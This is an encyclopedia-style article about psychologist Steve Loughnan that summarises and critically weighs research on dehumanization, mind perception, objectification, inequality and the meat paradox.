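# Steve Loughnan: social psychologist of dehumanization, mind perception and moral standing

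## Who is Steve Loughnan, and what does he study?

Steve Loughnan is a social psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, where he has held the Personal Chair of Social Psychology since 2024. He studies how people decide which beings have minds and which deserve moral concern. Most of his research is about dehumanization (seeing or treating people as less than fully human), objectification (seeing or treating people as mere objects), and how people think about the animals they eat. He separately studies economic inequality. He later worked on a smaller number of studies of virtual agents and artificial intelligence, all with collaborators.

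In most of this work, Loughnan studies when people attribute a mind and moral standing to another being, and when they deny them. A being has moral standing if how it is treated matters morally for its own sake. In *Objectification leads to depersonalization*, Loughnan, Haslam and colleagues (2010) compared how people judged objectified and non-objectified women. Participants attributed less mind and lower moral status to the objectified women. The comparison did not involve the women's actual mental lives. Loughnan measures what observers believe, which he can do without first settling who or what has a mind.

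### How people see minds

Mind perception means crediting another being with mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In that paper, the three Harvard psychologists tested whether people rank things on a single scale from less mind to more, as earlier researchers had generally assumed.

They built online surveys around 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a seven-week-old fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each capacity survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities, such as the capacity to feel pain. In further surveys, respondents made personal judgments, such as which character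 they liked more. The team collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

They then averaged the ratings for each character and ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated measures. The analysis produced two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel, and it included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy, among others. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control, and it also included memory, communication and thought. Respondents rated normal adults high on both. They saw the infant and the animals as having experience without much agency, God and the robot as having agency without much experience, and the dead woman as having neither.

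Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for only 8%, so the older view of mind as a single dimension was a reasonable approximation. The better argument for a second dimension is that experience and agency predict different moral judgments. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated .82 with agency and .22 with experience. When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the answers correlated .85 with experience and .26 with agency.

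That split matches an old distinction in moral philosophy. A moral agent can do right or wrong, and a moral patient can have right or wrong done to it. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, illustrate this with theft. If there is no thief, the missing object is merely lost, and if there is no victim, the person who took it has merely acquired something. Most adults are both agents and patients. A baby is only a patient, because people can wrong it but do not blame it for anything.

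The word "agency" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. In mind perception, it means the perceived capacity to plan and act, whereas moral agency is the capacity to do right or wrong and be held responsible for it. People tend to hold a being responsible when they see it as highly capable of planning and acting, but someone can believe that a chimpanzee plans without holding it morally responsible for what it does.

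Gray and Wegner also proposed that the more someone looks like a moral agent, the less they look like a moral patient. In one of their studies, 69 people read a story in which Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a flying shard cuts Roger's leg. Each character was either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held Sam less responsible when he was 5 than when he was 25, and they thought Roger felt more pain when he was 5.

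Gray and Wegner gave a geometrical explanation for the apparent conflict between this and the 2007 result, in which experience and agency were independent dimensions. A factor analysis fixes a plane, but the axes on it can be rotated and still describe the same data. Rotating experience (E) and agency (A) by 45 degrees gives new axes proportional to E + A, which is how much mind of any kind a being seems to have, and E − A, which is whether it seems more able to feel or to act.

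It also means that the study did not show that the mind itself divides into these two dimensions. The analysis used averages for 13 characters, and a different set of characters might have produced a different result. In an abstract that Bownds (2017) reproduced on his blog, psychologists called the two-part conclusion premature. Their own four studies found three groups of capacities, which they labeled body, heart and mind, and each group mixed aspects of experience with aspects of agency. They argued that the difference matters for research on dehumanization in particular. Agency and experience are still useful labels for what people see in others, and the link from perceived feeling to moral concern bears most directly on the topics Loughnan studies.

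### From Melbourne to Edinburgh

Loughnan's education is hard to document because his university profiles list no degrees, thesis, doctoral supervisor or dates of study. His early publications tie him to the University of Melbourne through Nick Haslam, a psychologist there and his most frequent early co-author, but their co-authorship is not evidence that Loughnan was Haslam's student.

The first of these papers appeared in 2007 under the name Stephen Loughnan. In *Animals and androids*, Loughnan and Haslam (2007) tested whether people implicitly associate some social groups with animals and others with automata. In *Dehumanization*, published the same year, Haslam, Loughnan and colleagues (2007) reviewed a shift in how psychologists understood dehumanization. Researchers had traditionally treated it as an extreme prejudice that opens the way to violence and cruelty. But the Melbourne group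 was studying subtle, everyday versions of it, using a theory that separates traits unique to humans from traits fundamental to being human.

By 2011 Loughnan was at the University of Kent in England. *Economic inequality is linked to biased self-perception* (Loughnan, Kuppens and colleagues, 2011) lists both Melbourne and Kent as his affiliations, gives Kent as the address for correspondence, and describes him as a postdoctoral research associate on a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Economic Inequality Is Linked To Biased Self-Perception*, also calls him a Kent research associate. He kept working with people at Kent. The university's repository holds six items of his from 2013 to 2019, most of them with Afroditi Pina or Eduardo Vasquez. They cover objectification, aggression, and the dehumanizing of lower-class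 people and of nations in the Greek debt crisis.

His profiles also don't give the year he moved to Edinburgh, but he was there by July 2023, when EASP's job notice *5-year Research Post for Social Psychologist at the University of Edinburgh* (2023) named "Dr. Steve Loughnan" as the contact. The promotion is better documented. The University of Edinburgh's *Resolutions Extant* (2025) includes a 2024 resolution for a Personal Chair of Social Psychology, and the university's *Promotions success for PPLS*, a notice from his school, names Loughnan as its holder. A personal chair is a professorship that a university awards to a specific person for their standing in the field.

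Steve Loughnan lists four research interests on his University of Edinburgh page. He studies how people come to see ethnic, gender and national outgroups as less than human, including through animal and robot metaphors. He also studies how objectifying people reduces moral concern for them, how people who love animals manage to eat them, and the psychological costs of economic inequality. He does not list artificial intelligence. The page is partly out of date, as it still names Mayu Koike as a current doctoral student.

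The University of Kent's *Prof Steve Loughnan* page, which belongs to a research group called SHARK, describes his work more narrowly. It lists his main interest as meat-eating and the social, cognitive and behavioral processes that support harming animals. He focuses on everyday harm and has recently extended this work to dairy and other harms that do not involve meat.

### The people he works with

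Haslam was Loughnan's most frequent co-author in the early work. The two wrote together on the theory of humanness, objectification, meat and inequality. Yoshihisa Kashima worked with them on culture and humanness, including a paper that compared how people in three cultures distinguish humans from nonhumans. *Attributing and denying humanness to others* (Haslam, Loughnan and colleagues, 2008), with Kashima and Paul Bain among the co-authors, reviewed the whole research program.

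Brock Bastian is Loughnan's main collaborator in research on animals. They have written about how people deny minds to the animals they eat and how classing an animal as food changes its perceived moral standing. In 2017 they published on the motives behind the meat paradox, the conflict between caring about animals and enjoying eating them. Jared Piazza led a 2015 paper with Loughnan and others on how people justify eating meat.

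Loughnan's work on machines came through collaborators. Koike, the doctoral student on the Edinburgh page, worked with him on virtual agents (software characters or assistants that respond to people). Ali Ladak and Matti Wilks wrote a review with him, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, on whether people see AIs as moral agents and moral patients. The three later wrote *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) with Jacy Reese Anthis, which compares perceptions of mind and morality across different kinds of AI.

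### Inequality and thinking well of oneself

Loughnan's inequality research differs somewhat from his other work, because its best-known study is about how people see themselves. Most people rate themselves above average on desirable qualities, a bias psychologists call self-enhancement. The bias is stronger in some countries than in others, and Loughnan and colleagues suspected that this depended more on how income is distributed than on culture. The standard explanation was that Westerners are individualists who want to stand out, while East Asians are collectivists who want to fit in.

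Loughnan and his colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,625 people in 15 countries on five continents. All were university students except the Americans, who were recruited online. Each person rated 20 traits and values twice on seven-point scales, once for how much of the trait they had compared with the average student (or the average person, in the American sample) and once for how desirable it was. The researchers measured self-enhancement as the slope linking the two ratings, so only people who claimed more of a trait when they thought it more desirable counted as self-enhancers. This is a better measure than a plain average, which would also count people who circle high numbers for everything.

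The analysis covered 1,553 people, after excluding 72 who had not given their age or gender. The average slope was 0.24, so people rated themselves about a quarter of a point higher for each extra point of desirability. Every country showed the bias, but the slope varied a lot and rose with the Gini coefficient, an index of income inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 100 (one person has all of it). The correlation across the 15 countries was .79. Adding individualism to the model did not improve it. Japan and Venezuela, for example, both score as highly collectivist, but Japan has low income inequality and a slope of 0.07, while Venezuela has high inequality and a slope of 0.40.

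That is a strong correlation, and it weakens the simple East–West explanation. But 15 countries are a small sample, however many people answer in each. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .79 with 15 data points runs from about .47 to .93. That interval assumes the countries were chosen at random, but they were mostly the places where the 19 authors worked. Unequal countries also differ from equal ones in wealth, history and many other ways, and the analysis controlled for only a few cultural scores. The authors suggested that inequality makes people compete for status and weakens norms of modesty, but they did not measure either.

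They also acknowledged that university students often do stand above the average person in their society, and more so in an unequal one. Asking students to compare themselves with other students helps, but the researchers thought it would be sounder to test people on the median income.

In the Association for Psychological Science release, Loughnan said the mechanism was unknown. He was bolder about policy, arguing that economic reform should attend to "how you distribute those riches" as well as to growth. There may be good reasons for that view, but one correlation between national inequality and students' self-ratings is weak evidence for it.

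Later studies linked inequality more closely to his main question. The Australian research listing ARDC has abstracts of two under his name. In one, from 2023, researchers used social media data and a survey across 41 regions and found that economic inequality was associated with more moral language online and harsher judgments of other people's actions. In the other, from 2022, they compared the size of people's moral circles, the range of things they think matter morally, across countries. Circles were smaller where people trusted each other less and where they perceived more inequality. Circle size was unrelated to the Gini coefficient, which had predicted self-enhancement well in 2011.

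## What did he find about seeing people as less than human?

Loughnan's studies of dehumanization build on a model that Nick Haslam published in 2006. Haslam noticed that few psychologists who wrote about dehumanization had explained what "humanness" is, even though that is what dehumanizers deny to others. He proposed that people understand humanness in two senses, and that denying each produces a different kind of dehumanization.

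### Two senses of humanness

Human uniqueness covers traits people think separate humans from animals, such as refinement, civility, moral sense and rational thought. Human nature covers traits people think are fundamental to being human, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. Other species may share these fundamental traits. Haslam compares them to a bird's wings, which are central to being a bird even though other animals have wings too.

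In three studies, Haslam and his Melbourne colleagues asked people to rate how far personality traits are unique to humans and how far they are part of human nature. Across traits, the two ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so people were treating these as different ideas. *Human, or Less than Human?*, the group's account for general readers in In-Mind, gives an example of each combination. People see imagination as both unique to humans and part of human nature, politeness as only unique to humans, curiosity as only part of human nature, and timidity as neither. They also think human-nature traits appear early in life and in every culture, while uniquely human traits come later, through learning.

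Someone who seems to lack uniquely human traits lacks what separates people from animals, so others should see them as animal-like. Someone who seems to lack human nature should come across as an object or a machine. Haslam expected the two forms to differ in other ways too:

| | Animal-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| What people deny | Human uniqueness | Human nature |
| How the person seems | Coarse, childish, driven by instinct | Cold, rigid, passive, interchangeable |
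| Typical emotion | Disgust or contempt | Indifference |
| Typical settings | Ethnic conflict, disability | Medicine, technology |

The two forms can occur together, as in Haslam's example of violent pornography, which both degrades women and treats them as objects. Neither form requires hatred. In this respect the model extends earlier work on "infrahumanization" by Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues. They found that people attribute uniquely human emotions, such as nostalgia and embarrassment, more readily to their own group than to outsiders, but attribute emotions that humans share with animals, such as fear and anger, equally to both.

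The two senses of humanness roughly match the two dimensions of mind perception. Human uniqueness resembles agency, which people attribute to robots more than to animals, and human nature resembles experience, which they attribute to animals more than to robots. But Haslam counts individual will as part of human nature, so a person who seems like a machine is seen as having less agency as well as less feeling. And racist stereotypes that liken people to animals often include the idea that those people barely feel pain, which denies them experience as well. The history of genocide suggests that likening people to animals does them no less harm than likening them to machines, whereas we would expect it to do less if moral concern depended only on perceived experience and animal comparisons left experience intact.

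### Artists, businesspeople and an invented group

In 2007, Loughnan and Haslam tested the model on two groups that people don't normally think of as victims of prejudice. They expected people to see artists as spirited but unrestrained, and so associate them with animals. They expected people to see businesspeople as rational but unfeeling, and so associate them with machines.

They used a go/no-go association task, which measures associations that people might not report if asked. Words flash on a screen, and the participant responds only to those that fit either of two categories, such as business and machines. People do better when they already associate the two categories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do I Hate Thee?*, the words included "briefcase" and "boardroom" for business, "easel" and "surrealism" for art, "platypus" and "kangaroo" for animals,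 and "software" for machines.

The results matched the predictions. Participants associated artists more with animals than with machines, and more with human-nature traits than with uniquely human ones. Both patterns reversed for businesspeople. Participants also associated human-nature traits more with animals than with machines, and uniquely human traits more with machines than with animals.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of association exist, and dislike is an unlikely explanation for them. It is weaker evidence that people see either group as less than human. The task compared animals with machines, so it shows which of the two people associate more with each group, but not whether they see that group as less human than anyone else. Some of the associations may also have a simpler explanation. People might connect briefcases with software because both are found in offices,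 without thinking of businesspeople as robots.

The 2007 study also couldn't show whether people first deny a group certain traits and then describe it with a nonhuman metaphor, or the other way round. Loughnan, Haslam and Yoshihisa Kashima examined this in 2009 with an invented group, so nobody could have a prior opinion of it. Participants who learned which human traits the group lacked inferred which kind of nonhuman it resembled, and those who learned the resemblance inferred the missing traits. This makes a casual metaphor more worrying, because it can lead people to infer things about a group that the speaker never said.

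The Melbourne researchers found similar patterns for real ethnic groups, though not always in the majority's favor. White Australians attributed more human-nature traits to themselves than to Asian Australians, while Asian Australians attributed more uniquely human traits to themselves than to white Australians. In *Afterimages of savages*, Saminaden, Loughnan and Haslam (2010) found that participants associated traditional peoples with animals and children more readily than people from industrialized societies. Participants also attributed fewer uniquely human traits to traditional peoples.

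### "White trash," "chavs" and "bogans"

The same idea applies to social class. Psychologists usually describe class stereotypes in terms of warmth and competence, with the poor seen as lacking competence. Haslam, Loughnan and their colleagues suspected this account was incomplete. In *Class stereotypes*, an article SBS republished, Haslam describes how Americans portray "white trash" as stupid, dirty and sexually unrestrained, while the British portray "chavs" as aggressive and feral, and Australians "bogans" as lovable but uncivilized.

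*Dehumanization and Social Class* (2014) reports three sets of studies on these stereotypes. The first compared their content in the United States, Britain and Australia. The three stereotypes were very similar, and in each country the traits people associated with the group correlated with those they associated with apes.

The second set of studies found the same resemblance without relying on derogatory labels. This matters because insults might bring to mind anything unpleasant, including apes. Neither favoritism toward one's own group nor a wish to justify the social system explained the resemblance. In the third set, the bogan stereotype resembled those of apes, rats and dogs even after the researchers accounted for warmth, competence and morality. That is the most convincing of the three results, because those dimensions capture much of what people mean by thinking badly of a group.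 However, the researchers ran this test only on the Australian stereotype.

### Seeing a person as an object

Haslam's model treats objectification as closely related to machine-like dehumanization. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum had already listed several things objectification can involve, including using a person as a tool, treating them as interchangeable with others, and ignoring their feelings. In their 2010 paper, Loughnan and colleagues found that people attribute less mind and moral status to objectified women. They then repeated the study with both men and women and added judgments of competence and pain. Objectified people also seemed less competent and less able to feel pain.

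In *Sexual Objectification Increases Rape Victim Blame and Decreases Perceived Suffering* (2013), Loughnan, Pina and colleagues showed 60 British undergraduates a photograph of "Laura," a student, waitress and part-time model. Half saw her in a bikini and half in jeans and a white top. All learned that the photo came from her modeling portfolio, so it did not show what she wore in the events they later read about. They rated her mind and their moral concern for her, then read an account in which a man she was dating raped her. Finally, they rated how much she was to blame and how much she had suffered.

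| Average rating | Bikini photo | Jeans photo |
|---|---|---|
| Mind (1–7) | 3.91 | 4.35 |
| Moral concern (1–7) | 5.00 | 5.82 |
| Blame (1–7) | 2.94 | 2.06 |
| Suffering, asked directly (1–6) | 5.17 | 5.47 |
| Suffering, measured indirectly | 4.07 | 4.68 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one on the direct question about suffering. For the indirect measure, participants said how long Laura would take to recover and how much counseling she should have. People may be unwilling to say that a rape victim suffered little, but still expect her to need less help. Blame was fairly low in both groups, but the difference between them was large for this kind of study, at 0.78 standard deviations.

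The researchers concluded that people blamed Laura more because they had withdrawn moral concern from her. A mediation analysis, which tests whether a third variable can account for a link between two others, supported this. But the researchers varied only the photograph, so something else about how people reacted to it could have changed both moral concern and blame.

The role of mind is less clear. If people lose moral concern for someone because they see less mind in her, ratings of mind and moral concern should correlate. In this study the correlation was only .03, and the mind ratings did not predict blame or suffering either. The mind scale was also rough. The researchers dropped four of its nine items (emotion, wishing, passion and desiring) because they fit poorly with the rest. The remaining five were planning, reasoning, logic, abstract thinking and feeling, so "less mind" here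 mostly meant less agency.

Objectification can also affect how people see themselves. *Internalizing objectification* (2017), by Loughnan, Baldissarri and colleagues, studied sexual objectification in 114 people and workplace objectification in 62. In both studies, objectified participants saw themselves as less warm, less competent and less human. In the workplace study they also saw themselves as less moral.

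### Less mind, or a different kind?

Kurt Gray, who co-wrote the 2007 mind survey, doubted that objectification simply makes someone seem to lack a mind. Gray, Knobe and colleagues proposed in *More Than a Body* (2011) that focusing on someone's body makes that person seem less able to plan and control themselves, but more able to feel.

In their first experiment, 159 people read about a student called Erin or Aaron and saw a photo of either the student's face alone or the face and upper body. They rated the student's capacities from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the same as the average person. Showing the body lowered agency ratings from 3.23 to 2.90 and raised experience ratings from 3.38 to 3.65. In a larger experiment with matched clothed and naked portraits of ten people, nakedness lowered agency ratings from 3.26 to 2.92 but raised experience ratings only from 3.18 to 3.28. Total perceived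 mind fell slightly, which partly supports the older view. In a further experiment, a sexualized picture of a woman produced higher experience ratings than a clothed picture of the same woman.

Gray and his co-authors also tested behavior by having participants choose tasks for a male partner. On 40 occasions, one of the options was an electric shock. The partner was an actor and received no shocks. People who had seen a photo of him shirtless chose the shock 8.0 times on average, compared with 13.7 times for those who had seen him in a shirt. The researchers took this as a sign that seeing someone as a body can increase moral concern. But they had told participants to give as many shocks as would be safe for that partner, so participants could have given fewer shocks only because a shirtless man looked more fragile.

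This conflicts with the 2010 finding on pain, as Gray and his co-authors acknowledged. They suggested that hostility might explain the difference, because in other research only men with hostile sexist attitudes had shown a reduced response to sexualized women in brain areas linked to thinking about minds. The choice of measures might also contribute. The three experience items in the first experiment barely correlated with one another, so the researchers dropped hunger and kept only pleasure and desire. A person who shows more skin may well seem more capable of desire without seeming more sensitive to pain. But the later experiments included pain, so the choice of measures can't explain the whole difference.

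Both research groups found that sexualized people seem less capable of thought and self-control. They disagree about whether these people also seem less capable of feeling, and the answer affects which form of dehumanization in Haslam's model applies. If sexualized people seem to feel a great deal but reason poorly, observers are treating them more like animals than like objects.

### Is it just dislike?

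Harriet Over, a psychologist at the University of York, raised a more basic challenge (Over, 2021). She criticized the idea that people see the victims of harm as similar to nonhumans and that this makes harming them easier. She cited a 2014 paper that Loughnan co-wrote as one example of research on the subtler forms of dehumanization.

One of the main objections concerns which traits researchers count as human. Warmth, civility and rationality are human traits, but they are also positive ones. Jealousy, arrogance and selfishness seem just as human, and people readily attribute them to groups they dislike. A study that measures only positive traits will make outsiders seem "less human" when participants may simply like them less.

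Over's colleague Florence Enock led seven experiments that used equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant traits. The groups included political opponents, immigrants and criminals. Participants attributed desirable traits more to their own group and undesirable ones more to the other group. Enock and her co-authors found no significant dehumanization of either kind.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called Over's account a straw man. They said psychologists in this field claim that people see some humans as less human than others, by degrees, not that people literally mistake outsiders for animals or that dehumanization always leads to harm. They also argued that a trait found only in humans, such as spite, is a good measure of humanness only if people also see it as especially indicative of being human. They added that many studies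 had already separated humanness from how pleasant a trait is.

Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, also thought Over was mainly attacking an exaggerated version of the research, though they agreed with some of her points. In her rejoinder, Over accepted that the "dehumanization hypothesis" is a family of theories rather than a single one, but stood by her criticism.

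In *Dehumanization after all* (2023), Vaes then retested the question with Enock's list of 60 traits. In each of two preregistered studies, about 120 British participants rated how typical each trait was of UK nationals and of immigrants, how positive it was, and how human it was. One study compared humans with other species, and the other compared them with robots. For each participant, Vaes calculated the correlation between how typical a trait was of a group and how human it was, after removing the effect of how positive it was.

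UK nationals came out as more human than immigrants in both studies. This is hard to attribute to dislike, because participants, who were mostly left-leaning, described immigrants more positively than their own group. But the correlations were tiny. In the comparison with other species, they averaged .08 for UK nationals and −.03 for immigrants, and a correlation of .08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The difference was fairly consistent from person to person, which is why Vaes could report a moderate effect size of 0.68. In the comparison with robots, the effect size was only 0.28 and came almost entirely from negative traits. For positive traits, the two groups had nearly identical correlations.

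Vaes's explanation is that people see their own group's flaws as human failings. According to In-Mind, individuals similarly see their own faults as more human than other people's. Vaes also agreed with the critics that researchers should not rely on a few fixed traits without controlling for how desirable they are. The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, since Enock recruited only right-wing voters for her immigration studies and Vaes did not. A small effect seems able to survive the control for desirability, at least with some methods and samples, and studies without the control have probably overstated it.

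The link to harm looks weaker still. In *Attribution of undesirable character traits rather than trait-based dehumanization predicts punishment decisions*, Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) found that whether participants saw a criminal's traits as desirable explained their punishment decisions better than whether they saw the traits as uniquely human. Brennan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Models of Subtle Dehumanization in Social Psychology*, which Over supervised, reports 11 studies with 1,748 participants in total, none of which found evidence of subtle dehumanization based on traits or emotions.

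This objection applies to some of Loughnan's own studies more than others. It is weakest against the bogan study, where the resemblance to animals remained after controlling for warmth, competence and morality. The 2007 study doesn't depend on dislike either. The objection is stronger against the study of rape victim blame, which did not measure how much participants liked Laura. If the bikini photo made them like her less, that could explain both the lower concern and the greater blame without any change in how human she seemed.

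Researchers still disagree about how many of the older infrahumanization studies failed to separate humanness from pleasantness. Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed that literature to gauge the problem in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* Vaes and colleagues (2026) continue to describe dehumanization as a general feature of social judgment, in which people see others as lesser humans. They list research on sexual objectification, medicine and human–AI interaction among the concept's uses.

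In *Real Dehumanization*, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith (2025) uses a much stricter definition of dehumanization: conceiving of people as subhuman creatures. He adds that dehumanizers can't help recognizing their victims as human too, and so see them as fully human and fully subhuman at once. By that standard, most of what Loughnan measured would not count as dehumanization. People can associate businesspeople with machines, for example, without believing that businesspeople are a lower kind of creature.

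## How do people care about animals and still eat them?

Most people like animals and don't want them to suffer, but most also eat meat. In 2010 Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian named this conflict the meat paradox. Someone can consistently believe both that animals matter and that killing them for food is acceptable, but the psychologists claim that many meat eaters feel a tension between the two, and that this tension changes how they see the animals.

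Their explanation relies on cognitive dissonance, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and that they try to remove the discomfort by changing one or the other. Some people give up meat, while those who keep eating it can decide that a cow can't suffer much, so eating it does little harm.

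On this account, eating meat or thinking about where it comes from causes discomfort, which leads people to see less mind in the animal. Seeing less mind lowers their moral concern for it, which relieves the discomfort and lets them keep eating meat. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### Eating beef, or just thinking of an animal as food

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian reported the first experiment in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010). Participants ate either dried beef or dried nuts, then rated their moral concern for animals and judged the moral status and mental states of a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status.

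The result for mind was weaker, because eating beef only indirectly reduced the mental states that participants attributed to the cow, through a third variable. Such an effect can appear even when the two groups' ratings barely differ. A popular account in The Conversation, *Why do we feel sick at the thought of eating dog*, gives the impression that the beef eaters simply rated the cow as having fewer mental capacities, which is a stronger result than the researchers claimed in the journal.

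Eating beef also makes people think of cows as food, and that alone, without any guilt, might change how they see cows. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, tested this with an animal that their participants had no part in eating. Eighty Americans who had never been to Papua New Guinea read about a tree kangaroo that lives there. One group read only general facts about it. A second group also read that storms often knock the animals out of trees and kill them. A third read that local people collect and eat the ones that die this way, and a fourth read that local people hunt and eat them.

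Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how much the animal would suffer if someone harmed it, and how much it deserved moral treatment. Both groups that read about eating rated it less able to suffer than the group that read only general facts. Hunting made no difference compared with collecting, and neither did death in a storm on its own. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect of killing. The overall F value for suffering, printed as 17.74, looks like a misprint, because the p-value beside it and the paper's other figures imply an F of about 5.

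The standardized coefficient linking the food label to perceived suffering was −0.40, and the one linking perceived suffering to moral concern was 0.51. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of about −0.21, enough to account for the whole overall difference in moral concern (−0.19), though that difference was not statistically significant (p = .097). Participants rated suffering and moral concern one after the other, so the study can't establish that lower perceived suffering caused the lower concern.

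In everyday life, people usually eat the animals they class as food, and Bratanova and her colleagues thought that both the classification and the dissonance from eating probably matter. Their design may also not have removed guilt entirely, since reading about tender kangaroo meat could remind people of their own dinners.

### Does denying an animal's mind make people feel better?

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, ran three studies with Australian students. In the first, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as pain, memory and planning. The more mind an animal seemed to have, the less willing they were to eat it (r = −.42), the worse they expected to feel about eating it (r = .77) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (r = .80). These are correlations between animals' average ratings, so they can't show whether seeing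 little mind in an animal leads people to eat it or the reverse.

The second study was an experiment in which 66 meat eaters looked at pictures of a cow and a sheep, both standing in grass, and rated each on 15 capacities from 1 to 7. They read that the first animal would move to other paddocks and spend its time grazing, and that the second would go to an abattoir and end up as meat in supermarkets. The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one going to slaughter 4.08 (d = 0.40, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Because the slaughter description always came second, the ratings could have fallen for another reason, such as boredom with the questionnaire.

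The third study used a control group to deal with this problem. Students rated a cow or a sheep, did something unrelated for 20 minutes, and were then asked to join a study of "consumer behavior" in which they might have to eat meat. Eight declined, leaving 120. Each student wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets to the supermarket. Half expected to taste that meat afterwards and half expected apple, and both foods were on the table while they wrote. While the experimenter fetched plates, the students rated the animal they had written about and reported their mood.

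Mind ratings fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among the students who expected to eat meat, but hardly changed among those who expected apple (4.40 to 4.38). This is the best evidence that a motive is involved, because both groups had just been thinking about meat production and only one was about to eat meat. The result is slightly at odds with the second study, in which a reminder was enough to lower ratings with no meat present. Bastian and his co-authors suggested that words like "butchered" in that study had been harder to ignore than the students' own essays, and that expecting an apple had let students avoid discomfort about eating meat.

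The evidence that denying mind makes people feel better is much weaker. Students who expected to eat meat reported slightly more negative mood than those who expected to eat apple (2.03 against 1.84), but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all students, those who lowered their mind ratings more felt less bad (r = −.19). The researchers also reported that expecting to eat meat had a significant indirect effect on mood through the change in mind ratings.

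They argued that the two groups should not differ much in mood, because students had already had the chance to deny the animal's mind before reporting how they felt. That may be true, but then the theory could have explained either result. The correlation also has another explanation, since someone who was never bothered by eating meat might both feel fine and think little of a cow's mental life. A better test would measure some students' mood before they rated the animal.

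### Do the results replicate?

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters, using preregistered methods. Both studies replicated, and the correlations between animals were almost the same as before, at −.45, .80 and .83.

When the team calculated the correlations across people rather than across kinds of animal, the correlation between perceived mind and willingness to eat weakened to −.06. So people see less mind in the kinds of animals they eat, but a person who sees more mind in animals generally is hardly less willing to eat them. The pattern also depends on which animals researchers choose. Jacobs and colleagues cite an earlier study by Possidónio and others that used mostly mammals and birds and found no link between perceived mind and edibility.

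Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, tested the effect of reminders in two further studies. They used pictures of slaughter as well as text, and asked participants to pick a meat dish to cook in the coming week. The two papers calculate d differently, so it is easier to compare the drop in points on the seven-point mind scale:

| Study | Participants | Reminder | Drop in perceived mind |
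|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, second study | 66 | Text | 0.22 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | Text | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | Text and picture | 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 117 | Text and picture | 0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 115 | Text only | 0.04 (not significant) |

The effect seems to be real but small. In their first study, Tan and his co-authors found that the order of the descriptions made no difference, which answers the worry about boredom. With text only, they failed to replicate the effect, though not clearly, because the drop was not significantly smaller than with pictures. They also asked about cows or pigs in general instead of the animal in the picture. They cite one other study, by Kunst and Hohle in 2016, that found no effect of reminders on perceived mind.

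In both of their studies, people who attributed less mind to animals felt less bad, but the correlation was statistically significant only in the second (.20, p = .002), not in the first (.14, p = .068). Neither team repeated the meat-tasting experiment, so the best evidence that this denial is motivated still comes from the original experiment with 120 students.

If dissonance explains the effect, people who care more about animals should feel more conflict and deny more mind. Tan and his co-authors measured compassion in both studies, and empathy and solidarity with animals in the first. None of these predicted stronger denial. People more committed to meat did deny more mind, but only in the second study. The authors consider their results mostly consistent with dissonance, and suggest that the most caring people may stay conflicted or give up meat. That is possible, but the lack of a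 link between concern for animals and denial looks like a bigger problem for the theory than they allow. The paper also isn't a fully independent check, since Bastian co-wrote it and Loughnan was its handling editor.

### How meat eaters defend the habit

People can also justify eating an animal without downplaying its mind. The psychologist Melanie Joy proposed that they defend meat as natural, normal and necessary. *Rationalizing Meat Consumption* (2015), which Loughnan co-wrote with Piazza, Ruby and others, added "nice," meaning that meat tastes good, and called the set the 4Ns. The researchers asked 176 meat-eating students in Pennsylvania and 107 American adults online for three reasons why it is OK to eat meat. The 4Ns covered 83% of the students' reasons and 91% of the adults'. Necessity was the most common reason in both groups, even though the main American association of dietitians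 has said people can get enough protein without meat.

In the later studies, people who endorsed the 4Ns more strongly also attributed less mind to animals, cared about fewer of them and felt less guilty about what they ate. Men endorsed them more than women did, according to Lancaster University (2015), whose press release quotes Piazza calling the 4Ns a tool to "diffuse the guilt." The guilt finding is only a correlation, and people who already feel no guilt may simply find the arguments more convincing. People who are asked why eating meat is OK will also give reasons whether or not those reasons explain why they eat it. Researchers are still using the scale, and *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye*, from October 2025, adapts it for use there.

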